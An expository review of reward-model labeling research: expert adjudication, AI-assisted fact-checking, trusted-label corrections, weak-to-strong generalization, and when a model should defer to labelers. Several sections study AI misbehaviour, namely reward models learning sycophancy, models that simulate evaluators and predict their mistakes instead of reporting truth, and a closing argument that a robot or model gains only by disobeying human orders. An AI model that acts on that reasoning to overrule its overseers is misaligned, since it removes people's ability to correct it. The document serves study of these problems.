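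An AI judge's uncertainty is another possible signal, but a judge may be uncertain because it lacks information or because people disagree. More labels help only in the first case. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated the two on 3,113 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labeled. The judge predicted how people would split, and each selection rule chose a tenth of the items for more labels. Choosing items by the estimated uncertainty from missing information removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so a developer may not need the more complicated method. The judge's stated confidence didn't help because it averaged above 90 out of 100 and didn't track the judge's errors.

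### What adjudicators see and record

Cecil and Freedman recruited medical experts and professional fact-checkers through Prolific, an online recruiting site. Each adjudicator first judged a section alone, then read the first labelers' and GPT-5's comments on it. The medical experts could then revise their judgment, while the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. In 12% of their initial judgments, the experts wanted to do more research before deciding, so adjudicators need time as well as expertise.

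The comments led some experts to report an error where they had seen none. These experts may have learned something, or, as Cecil and Freedman warn, a persuasive but mistaken comment may have swayed them. Recording each expert's judgment before and after they read the comments at least shows how often it changes.

A stricter design hides the earlier verdicts from the second expert. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels on product data, a second expert saw neither the first expert's label nor the judges' vote. Agreement between the two experts is then better evidence that the label is right, because the second could not copy the first. But the second expert also can't respond to the first one's reasons.

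*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments, gives a good example of what to record. A senior validator settled disagreements between two labelers, and a small panel took the hardest cases. The researchers kept both original labels, the labelers' confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. For preference labels, a developer should also record what the adjudicator knew and the reason for the ruling, so that others can later tell whether the adjudicator found a factual mistake or disliked the style.

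### How well expert panels do

Each of the first medical labelers caught only about a fifth of the errors that the adjudicators identified. Many of the missed errors were serious, and the experts called the problem major in 35% of their initial judgments. But part of the difference arose because the adjudicators could count missing information and false citations as errors, which the first labelers' instructions left out.

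Experts also disagree with each other. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed 80% of the time by chance because they called about 89% of these sections wrong. The fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, against 62% by chance. Agreement is hardest on contested sections like these, but they are also the ones that get sent to experts. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), experienced dermatologists reviewed medical images for wrong labels, and their agreement was about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One expert's ruling on a disputed item is therefore weak evidence of what another expert would decide.

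### Asking the original labeler again

Having the original labeler review a disputed label protects best against value substitution, but there is little evidence on how well this works. The developer also has to allow for labelers changing their minds without new information, as happened with 32% of answers after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

A fair test would therefore show new information to a random half of the labelers and ask the other half to choose again without it. If 45% of the first group changed their choice and 32% of the second did, the information would account for the 13-percentage-point difference. If the informed group switched mostly toward shorter answers while the other group switched equally often in both directions, that would be good evidence that the original choices had a length bias by the labelers' own standard.

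### Giving people AI help

AI help improves people's judgments when it gives them evidence, but showing them the AI's verdict can make their judgments worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

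The researchers then compared several kinds of help on the 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help improved accuracy when the AI's verdict, which people couldn't see, was right, and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. The two effects canceled out. With evidence alone and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

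Written critiques have had similar results. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI answers, in which people working with the model did no better than the model alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 difficult items. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

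The benefit can also disappear as people gain experience. In a later round, Jain and colleagues found that unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing people evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who uses AI help should keep testing it against unaided judgment.

### Written rules applied by a model

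A model can apply written rules to far more labels than people can review, and it does well when the rule concerns facts. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and 80% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. In *SynthAVE*, an expert overturned only 12 of 400 labels that most judges on an AI panel had supported, and none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous.

Rules about values are harder to apply. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the constitution discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to favor it. Writing a rule down therefore doesn't ensure that the model follows it, though this rule did let the researchers recognize the failure. None of these results shows that a model with a rubric can replace people in judging tone or the right amount of detail.

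### Correcting an overall rate

A small trusted set can correct an estimate from a much larger, biased set. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method, which uses the trusted set to measure how biased the larger set is.

Suppose a model picks the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. The developer draws another 400 pairs at random from the same source and has experts judge them. The model picks the longer answer in 61% of the 400 and the experts in 52%, so the model overstates the preference for length by nine percentage points. The corrected estimate is

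62% − (61% − 52%) = 53%.

If the model and the experts disagree on 15% of the 400 pairs, the counts are:

| | Experts pick longer | Experts pick shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks longer | 196 | 48 | 244 |
| Model picks shorter | 12 | 144 | 156 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. It has one part for each set:

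(0.15 − 0.09²) / 400 + (0.62 × 0.38) / 10,000.

The square root of the first part is 1.9 percentage points. The large set adds so little that the total standard error is also about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 57%. The 400 expert judgments alone would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Matching the corrected estimate without model labels would take about 660 expert judgments, so the 10,000 model labels save the developer about 260 expert judgments.

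The developer can also give the model's labels less than full weight. With the best weight for this example, about 0.7, the estimate becomes 52.7% and the standard error falls to 1.8 points. Chen and colleagues show that, for choices between two options, no estimate is more precise in large samples than this weighted estimate with the best weight, unless it makes further assumptions.

The same calculation works if the 10,000 labels come from people. It can then help determine how much of the length effect to remove, a question that length correction leaves open. If the answers differ only in length, a 62% preference gives the longer answer a lead of 0.49 in the Bradley–Terry model, and a 53% preference gives it a lead of 0.12. The developer should therefore subtract 0.37 from the lead and keep the remaining 0.12. The confidence interval for the correction runs from 0.22 to 0.52, so 400 rulings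 establish its direction more reliably than its size.

All of this requires the trusted set to be a random sample. Suppose the model overstates the preference for length by 24 points on the most disputed quarter of pairs and by four points on the rest, which averages to nine. If the experts reviewed only the disputed pairs, the developer would subtract 24 points from the model's 62% and get 38% instead of 53%. Rulings on disputed pairs are useful for correcting those pairs' labels, but to use them for an overall estimate, a developer must know each pair's chance of selection and weight the rulings accordingly.

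An average correction can also be wrong for every kind of prompt. The nine-point correction might need to be 18 points on requests for advice and zero on questions about code. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts an AI judge's probabilities for many groups of items at once, including groups that the developer hasn't named. It reports smaller errors within groups and better predictions of people's choices. But correcting accurately for small groups requires more trusted labels. If the 400 rulings were split equally among ten groups, each group's correction would have a standard error of about six points.

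### Training with trusted labels: CleanRM

An overall error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, and training a reward model requires a correction for each one. CleanRM, Pan and colleagues' method for estimating two error rates, uses a trusted set to let those rates vary from answer to answer. It assumes that the trusted labels are correct and cover the same mix of answers as the other labels.

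The method first guesses both error rates for each answer, μ for good answers marked bad and ν for bad answers marked good. It then replaces each recorded label, 1 for good or 0 for bad, with

(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With rates of 5% and 30%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.08 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.46. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to the true labels. The method then fits the rates to the trusted labels and corrects the training loss, as described earlier.

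Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels in three datasets as the trusted set and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
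| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best rival that uses them | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rates vary made a large difference. The trusted labels mattered less than one might expect, since SelectiveRM came fairly close without them. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error. After training with the reward models, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with no correction.

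The trusted labels in these tests were perfect because they were the labels that nobody had flipped, whereas real adjudicators would make mistakes. CleanRM is also limited to rating single answers, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to pairs for later work.

### Training with trusted labels: ABC-Align

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work with pairs and bring the prediction-powered estimate into training. They assume that the trusted set is a random sample of the same pairs, and that a model can label both it and a much larger set. At each step, training combines three updates:

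a × (trusted labels) + b × (model's labels on the large set) + (1 − a − b) × (model's labels on the trusted set).

With a and b both equal to 1, this adds the first two updates and subtracts the third, just as the earlier estimate was 52 + 62 − 61. That version is unbiased but imprecise when there are few trusted labels. A smaller a makes the updates steadier but leaves a share 1 − a of the model's bias in place. In the length example, a = ½ would keep 4.5 of the nine points.

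ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training to minimize the total error from bias and imprecision. When the large set is very large, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the model's bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variation in the trusted updates that the model's labels can't explain. If the two terms in the denominator are equal, a is 0.5. Four times as many trusted labels would raise it to 0.8.

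The researchers tested the method on a Skywork dataset of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the recorded choice for 1% to 10% of the pairs and replaced the others with a model's choice or a simulated one. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the other labels flipped at random, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 77% of new pairs. An earlier unbiased method gave 70%, and training on the trusted labels alone gave 64%.

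Real models' errors are less random, so the researchers also used small reward models to label the large set, with 5% trusted labels. They report that these models disagreed with people mostly about style, such as verbosity and formatting.

| Agreement between the labeling model and people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
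| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The model in the last row had random output weights and agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align gained five percentage points over trusted labels alone. This is puzzling because the theory predicts that ABC-Align should do about as well as the unbiased method in this case. Part of its advantage may therefore come from something other than the information in the labels, perhaps from less overfitting to the trusted ones.

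The method also worked for policies. A DPO policy trained with 5% trusted labels ranked 72% of new pairs correctly, while a policy trained on six times as many trusted labels and no others ranked 68% correctly. In all the preference tests, however, the trusted labels and the test labels were the dataset's own recorded choices. The results show that ABC-Align reproduces a trusted standard well from few examples, but they would look the same if that standard favored padding.

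### Rewarding careful labeling

Developers can also use trusted items to get better labels in the first place, by mixing them with ordinary items and paying a bonus to labelers who answer them correctly. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* used a penalty instead. Known-answer items made up 2% of the work, and labelers whose agreement fell too low had to stop and retrain.

A bonus works less well than simple statistics suggest, because labelers can adjust to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a labeler who weighs the bonus against the effort. If effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong decision about the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of test items n grew. But a labeler who is almost sure to pass can reduce their effort until passing becomes uncertain again. When the developer sets the bonus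 to get the intended effort, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

They recommend a few tens to a hundred items, with clear answers and the same format as the rest. If these items make up 2% of the pairs, a labeler would have to judge 2,500 pairs to see 50 of them. In a test with 90 labelers, mistakes on realistic items predicted poor work elsewhere better than mistakes on obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The test shows that realistic items reveal careless labelers, but not that a bonus makes them more careful.

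The choice of items can also introduce a bias. Liu and colleagues find candidates by selecting the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts then check them. If that reward model favors long answers, the longer answer will win in many of these pairs, and labelers will learn that choosing it earns the bonus. Including as many items where the shorter answer is right would remove that incentive. Questions of taste shouldn't carry a bonus, because labelers with a minority view would have to hide it to earn the money.

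### The adjudicators' own biases

Experts and the people who write rules have biases too, and a trusted set passes them on. Suppose that informed users would pick the longer answer in 57% of the 400 pairs, but the experts dislike repetition and pick it in 52%. The corrected estimate is 53% when it should be 58%, and the standard error of 1.9 points doesn't include this mistake. The definition of an error also affects the result. When Cecil and Freedman let adjudicators count missing information as an error, that choice alone raised the count of errors the first labelers had missed.

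The best defense of adjudication is that others can challenge a named judge who gives a written reason, whereas thousands of labelers who share a habit of choosing longer answers never have to explain it. For example, anyone can check an adjudicator's claim that an answer's last paragraph repeats its first. If the adjudicator writes only that the answer feels too long, the developer can see that the ruling expresses a taste and restore the original label.

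This defense holds only if the reasons are available to people outside the team, including the labelers, and a successful challenge changes the label. It is also stronger for facts than for tastes, because a challenger can produce evidence against a factual claim but can only disagree with a taste.

On matters of taste, a second panel is more informative than a longer explanation. Suppose beginners judge the same 400 pairs and pick the longer answer in 60% of them. The corrected estimate would be 61% by their standard and 53% by the experts'. If the two panels differ on 15% of the pairs, that 8-point gap is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The developer then has to choose whose preference to reward, and can call the result error correction only where both panels overrule the original labelers.

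## Letting a stronger model disagree with its labels

A trusted set requires people who judge better than the labelers, and for some answers, such as a long and subtle program, a developer may find nobody who does. A capable language model may be another source of correction. If it learned during pretraining what makes a program correct or a statement true, the labels only have to indicate which of the qualities it recognizes should earn a high score. A model that knows who leads South Africa could learn from mostly accurate labels that accuracy matters, and then score the accurate answer higher even where a labeler chose the other one.

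### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the labelers. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor then labeled the other half, mistakes included, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels, and called its accuracy the ceiling. Their main measure is

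performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered 50% of the gap. A student that only copies its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does worse scores below zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

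Burns and colleagues leave this difference unexplained. One possible reason is that pretraining teaches a model more about which statements are true than about which of two answers a ChatGPT labeler will like. Consistent with this, recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained on the text of the answers, without any preferences. It reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training when accuracy on correct labels was highest. They call this cheating because their setup assumes no correct labels exist, but a developer with a set of trusted labels could do it.

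For reward modeling, the "correct" labels were the human labelers' own choices. The 10% therefore measures how well a student recovered those choices from a small model's imitation of them. A student that had overruled the labelers' length bias would have scored worse.

The student can only recover what it already represents. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. The paper also derives a limit for a simplified student that starts close enough to the correct solution. If d is the student's distance from that solution, training is sure to bring it closer only while

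μd² > φd, or d > φ/μ,

where μ is the strength of the pull toward the correct solution and φ is a bound on the supervisor's systematic bias. Doubling the bias doubles the distance at which guaranteed progress ends.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answer. The student trains toward a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own verdict:

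target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict.

The verdict is 1 if the student currently favors answer A and 0 if it favors B. This description puts the dividing line at 50% for simplicity, but the researchers set it so that half of each batch falls on either side. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so they begin by following the labels.

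Suppose the supervisor gives A an 80% chance of being right and the student gives it 40%. Ordinary training would pull the student toward A with a strength of 0.4, the difference between the two. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 20%. The student therefore overrules the label, and training pulls it toward B with a strength of 0.2.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

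The formula doesn't account for which answer is better, so it treats justified and unjustified disagreement with the label the same way. If the student in the example had started at 60% instead of 40%, its target would have been 95%. The same label can leave the student nearly certain of A or fairly sure of B, depending on which way it already leaned. A student that leans toward long answers for no good reason will become more confident in that preference, even when the label correctly favors the short one.

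Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report a case where the confidence loss reduced accuracy. They used GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The loss raised the student's accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2%, but lowered it from 65.9% to 62.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. That was below the supervisor's own BoolQ score of 64.9%, so the student recovered −11% of the gap.

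For reward models, a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on one public preference dataset and tested them on others about the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. One student trained with the confidence loss recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF, but scored 0.39 percentage points below its supervisor on Anthropic's harmlessness data. A recovery that large arises when the supervisor and the ceiling are almost equally accurate, so that even a small gain is many times the gap.

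Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces general knowledge from pretraining with patterns specific to one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from the pretrained model's. In one test, this raised the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though some students still did worse than their supervisors on new data.

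### Trusting the student only where it knows the answer

Lang, Huang and Li's selective method lets the student disagree only when there is evidence that it is right. They first give the student questions from a different dataset, where the correct answers are known, and train a classifier to predict which ones the student gets right. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer if the classifier gives that answer at least an 80% chance of being correct. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy with GPT-2 as the supervisor.

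| Method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (passages) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Selective method | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method did best on all three tasks, but recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ. Its advantage depends on the known answers, which serve as a trusted set. A developer could build such a classifier for preference labels from pairs that differ in checkable facts, but a high score from it would not show that the student matches users on questions of taste.

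### What students inherit from biased supervisors

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels with the same number of errors in different patterns. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flipped labels were chosen at random, but they soon learned and reproduced the pattern when the labels of the longest prompts were flipped. In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's label to every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from roughly 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from roughly 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

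Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why the pattern matters. For a student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features, they prove that

student's squared error = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

The floor is the error that would remain even with correct labels. Suppose it is 1, and the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which 4 comes from length bias and 1 from unrelated quirks. A student that can represent length but not the quirks inherits only the length bias, so its error is 1 + 4 = 5, no better than its supervisor's. If it can represent the quirks but not length, its error is 1 + 1 = 2. In the paper's example, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

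Any capable language model can represent an answer's length, so this theory predicts that it will fully inherit its labelers' length bias. Burns and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend, in which larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes. The results are compatible because the theory describes a student that fits the labels as well as its features allow, while Burns and colleagues trained their students briefly on limited data. A small language model's mistakes are also probably harder to learn than a rule like "longer is better".

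A developer can't tell from predictions alone which errors a student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the correct answers, so every supervisor and every student makes the same predictions in both. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. Telling the two situations apart takes some correct labels, but the number needed depends on how many questions about the supervisors remain open, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover students with fixed features, so they don't directly apply to a language model whose features change during training.

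The mix of items matters as well. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that rely on misleading cues, such as the background in photographs of birds. A small share of the images, 5% in the Waterbirds dataset, shows a bird against an unusual background. In the simplest version of their theory, the student has unlimited weak labels and represents backgrounds in a different way from the supervisor. Leaving out a factor that both errors share, they are

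supervisor's error = k + (t − s)² × m,

student's error = 1 + (u − s)² × m.

Here s, u and t are the shares of unusual images in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test. The number m measures how sharply the supervisor separates unusual images from ordinary ones, and k, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation is. With k = 2, m = 20, s = 40% and t = 50%, the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1.0 if u is also 40%, but 2.8, worse than the supervisor's, if u is only 10%.

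Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When supervisors had trained on skewed data, students beat them by the most, on average, if the students' data had the same skew. The lead shrank as the researchers balanced the students' data, probably because the supervisor makes most of its mistakes on unusual images, so a balanced set contains more wrong labels. By the same reasoning, if a developer adds pairs in which the shorter answer is better and has biased labelers judge them, the reward model may have more errors to learn.

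As a remedy, the researchers retrained the student on the items where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with a label less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4.3% to 11.7% depending on the dataset. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, the confident items included fewer unusual images, so part of the benefit came from avoiding the wrong labels. Accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group still improved by a relative 21% on Waterbirds.

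### Describing the evaluator

A developer can describe a labeler's weaknesses to the model instead of hiding them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, then describes a better evaluator when people use the model. The model can then learn to associate a bias in the rewards with the biased evaluator rather than apply it in every situation.

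In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, with a description of the viewpoint in each prompt. They then tested it with the description "UNBIASED", which did not appear in training. A Claude model judged 64.8% of its paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% after training with randomly shuffled ones. The original Llama model scored 82.0%, so the descriptions only reduced the damage from the slanted articles. Another Claude model wrote those articles, and Harris and colleagues warn that the judge may favor the style of a related model.

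The second experiment tested sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. If the answer was right, agreeing earned at least 1 and disagreeing earned nothing. During training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and the prompt described it. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to use the description and three stayed sycophantic.

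Honest answers earned more than sycophantic ones whenever s was below 1, so part of the training already rewarded honesty, and the model could identify that part from the description. Without descriptions, and with s spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as correcting it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use information about its evaluator, but not that it can learn to be honest from feedback that always favors agreement.

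A developer could apply the method to reward models by recording each labeler's time limit, expertise and access to sources, and then asking the model for the score that a careful expert with unlimited time would give. Sharma and colleagues' truthfulness prompt, which made Claude 2's reward model select less sycophantic answers, suggests this might work to some extent. But the model's concept of a careful expert would come largely from pretraining, along with any values it absorbed there.

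### Learning to predict the labelers' mistakes

A model that can recognize a labeler's mistake may also be able to predict it, and predicting it lowers the training loss. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and labelers choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer but only 40% when it is shorter. Then 65% of their labels are right. One reward model scores the better answer higher by the same amount in every pair. Another has learned how labelers respond to both length and quality.

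| Reward model | Scores the better answer higher | Agrees with new labels | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports which answer is better | 100% of pairs | 65% | 0.65 |
| Predicts what labelers choose | 50% of pairs | 75% | 0.50 |

A model that predicts the labelers' answers fits the training data better than one that predicts the truth. It also does better on new labels from the same people, so an ordinary comparison would select it. More capable models could widen this difference in fit by predicting subtler mistakes. Measured against the truth, however, the model that predicts labelers has been less accurate than the labels themselves, by 43% of the gap between the labels' accuracy and perfect accuracy.

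In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the underlying problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a model to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't check. They distinguished a model that reports what it believes from a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Both give the same answers where people judge correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on an engineer's verdicts to say whether code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict either the code's correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two predictions differ only when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

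Friedl and colleagues prove two versions of this concern. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions must simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the training process doesn't favor some equally successful models over others.

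Ordinary reward modeling meets neither condition. Training stops well short of the highest possible reward, and it favors some solutions over others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, so a model that already has a clear concept of truth might start using it before learning the labelers' exceptions. But this advantage disappears if the exceptions are also simple, and labelers' preference for longer answers is very simple.

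The disagreement therefore depends on which is easier for a pretrained model to learn, the quality of an answer or a person's opinion of it. Knowing what is true helps a model predict many kinds of text. But people wrote most of that text, so pretraining also teaches the model what people believe, including their common mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic because pretraining gave their student models little practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models.

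### Observations that would favor each prediction

A direct test would be to train reward models of several sizes on the same human labels, then evaluate them against trusted labels on pairs that labelers usually get wrong. The pairs should cover length, agreement with the user, and factual errors.

| Measurement | Expected if models generalize past mistakes | Expected if models learn to predict mistakes |
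|---|---|---|
| Larger reward models | Agree with the trusted labels more often | Agree with the labelers' mistakes more often |
| Longer training on the same labels | Accuracy on trusted labels keeps rising or levels off | Accuracy on trusted labels rises, then falls |
| Random errors replaced by an equal number of patterned ones | Little change in accuracy | A large drop in accuracy |

The existing evidence is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes, which favors the first prediction. Their reward-modeling results favor the second, because when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The tests with patterned errors also favor the second.

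All of these results come from models supervising models. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with people who know much less than the model, such as third-grade students, to test what happens when the model has already learned how its labelers think from pretraining. A reward model could also reject a labeler's false claim about South African politics and still copy the same labeler's preference for length, so a developer would need good results for a particular bias before letting the model overrule labelers on it.

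## When deferring to labelers is safer than correcting them

A reward model that overrules its labelers can be right more often than they are, but only if its assumptions about them are accurate enough. Most of the theory on how accurate those assumptions must be comes from research on robots that take orders from people. A robot that acts on a wrong idea of what a person wants can do worse than one that always obeys, even though the obedient robot repeats the person's mistakes.

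### Why any gain requires disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action, and the robot has to infer the weights from the orders. Two quantities describe the robot:

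obedience = probability that the robot follows the order,

autonomy advantage = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action).

When the robot obeys, it takes the same action the person ordered, so it gains nothing over the person. It can therefore do better than the person only in rounds where it disobeys.

The main theorem is that a robot's autonomy advantage is never negative if it draws the correct conclusions from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest expected value. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so picking the best option by a correct estimate can't be worse on average than obeying. Over time, as the estimate approaches the true weights, the robot comes to obey only the orders that were best anyway, and it recovers all the value lost to the person's mistakes. Blind obedience is the best strategy only if the person makes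 no mistakes. A less reliable person leaves more to gain, but the robot also learns more slowly from that person's orders.

The same reasoning applies to preference labels. Suppose answer A is better in 90% of pairs of a certain kind, and labelers pick the better answer 80% of the time. Even when a labeler picks B, A is still better 69% of the time, so a reward model should always score A higher. It will then be right in 90% of these pairs, ten percentage points more than the labelers, and the whole gain comes from overruling them in the 26% of pairs where they pick B. But if the 90% estimate is wrong and A is better in only 60% of the pairs, the reward model will be right 60% of the time, while deferring to the labelers would have made it right 80% of the time.

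### When the model leaves out something labelers value

A robot or reward model can go wrong in this way by missing one of the things people care about. Suppose the true value of each of two answers to a medical question is its quality plus 0.8 times its caution.

| | Quality | Caution | True value | Score from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

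The labeler correctly picks B over A. A reward model that measures only quality scores A 0.3 higher, so an error model built on it will treat the label as a mistake.

More labels make this diagnosis look stronger. In the Bradley–Terry model, 62% of labelers will pick B, the more cautious answer, while the scores based on quality predict 43%. A developer who finds the same gap wherever one answer is more cautious may conclude that labelers have a systematic bias toward caution and subtract 0.8 from the reward for cautious answers. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty weight τ is 0.2, the policy will then give the cautious answer 18% of the time. With the right reward, which leaves the 0.8 in, it would do so 92% of the time.

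Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose model either lacked relevant features or included irrelevant ones, with ten possible actions in each round. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the true model, but eventually reached the maximum advantage because they learned to give those features no weight. The paper therefore recommends erring toward a more complex model.

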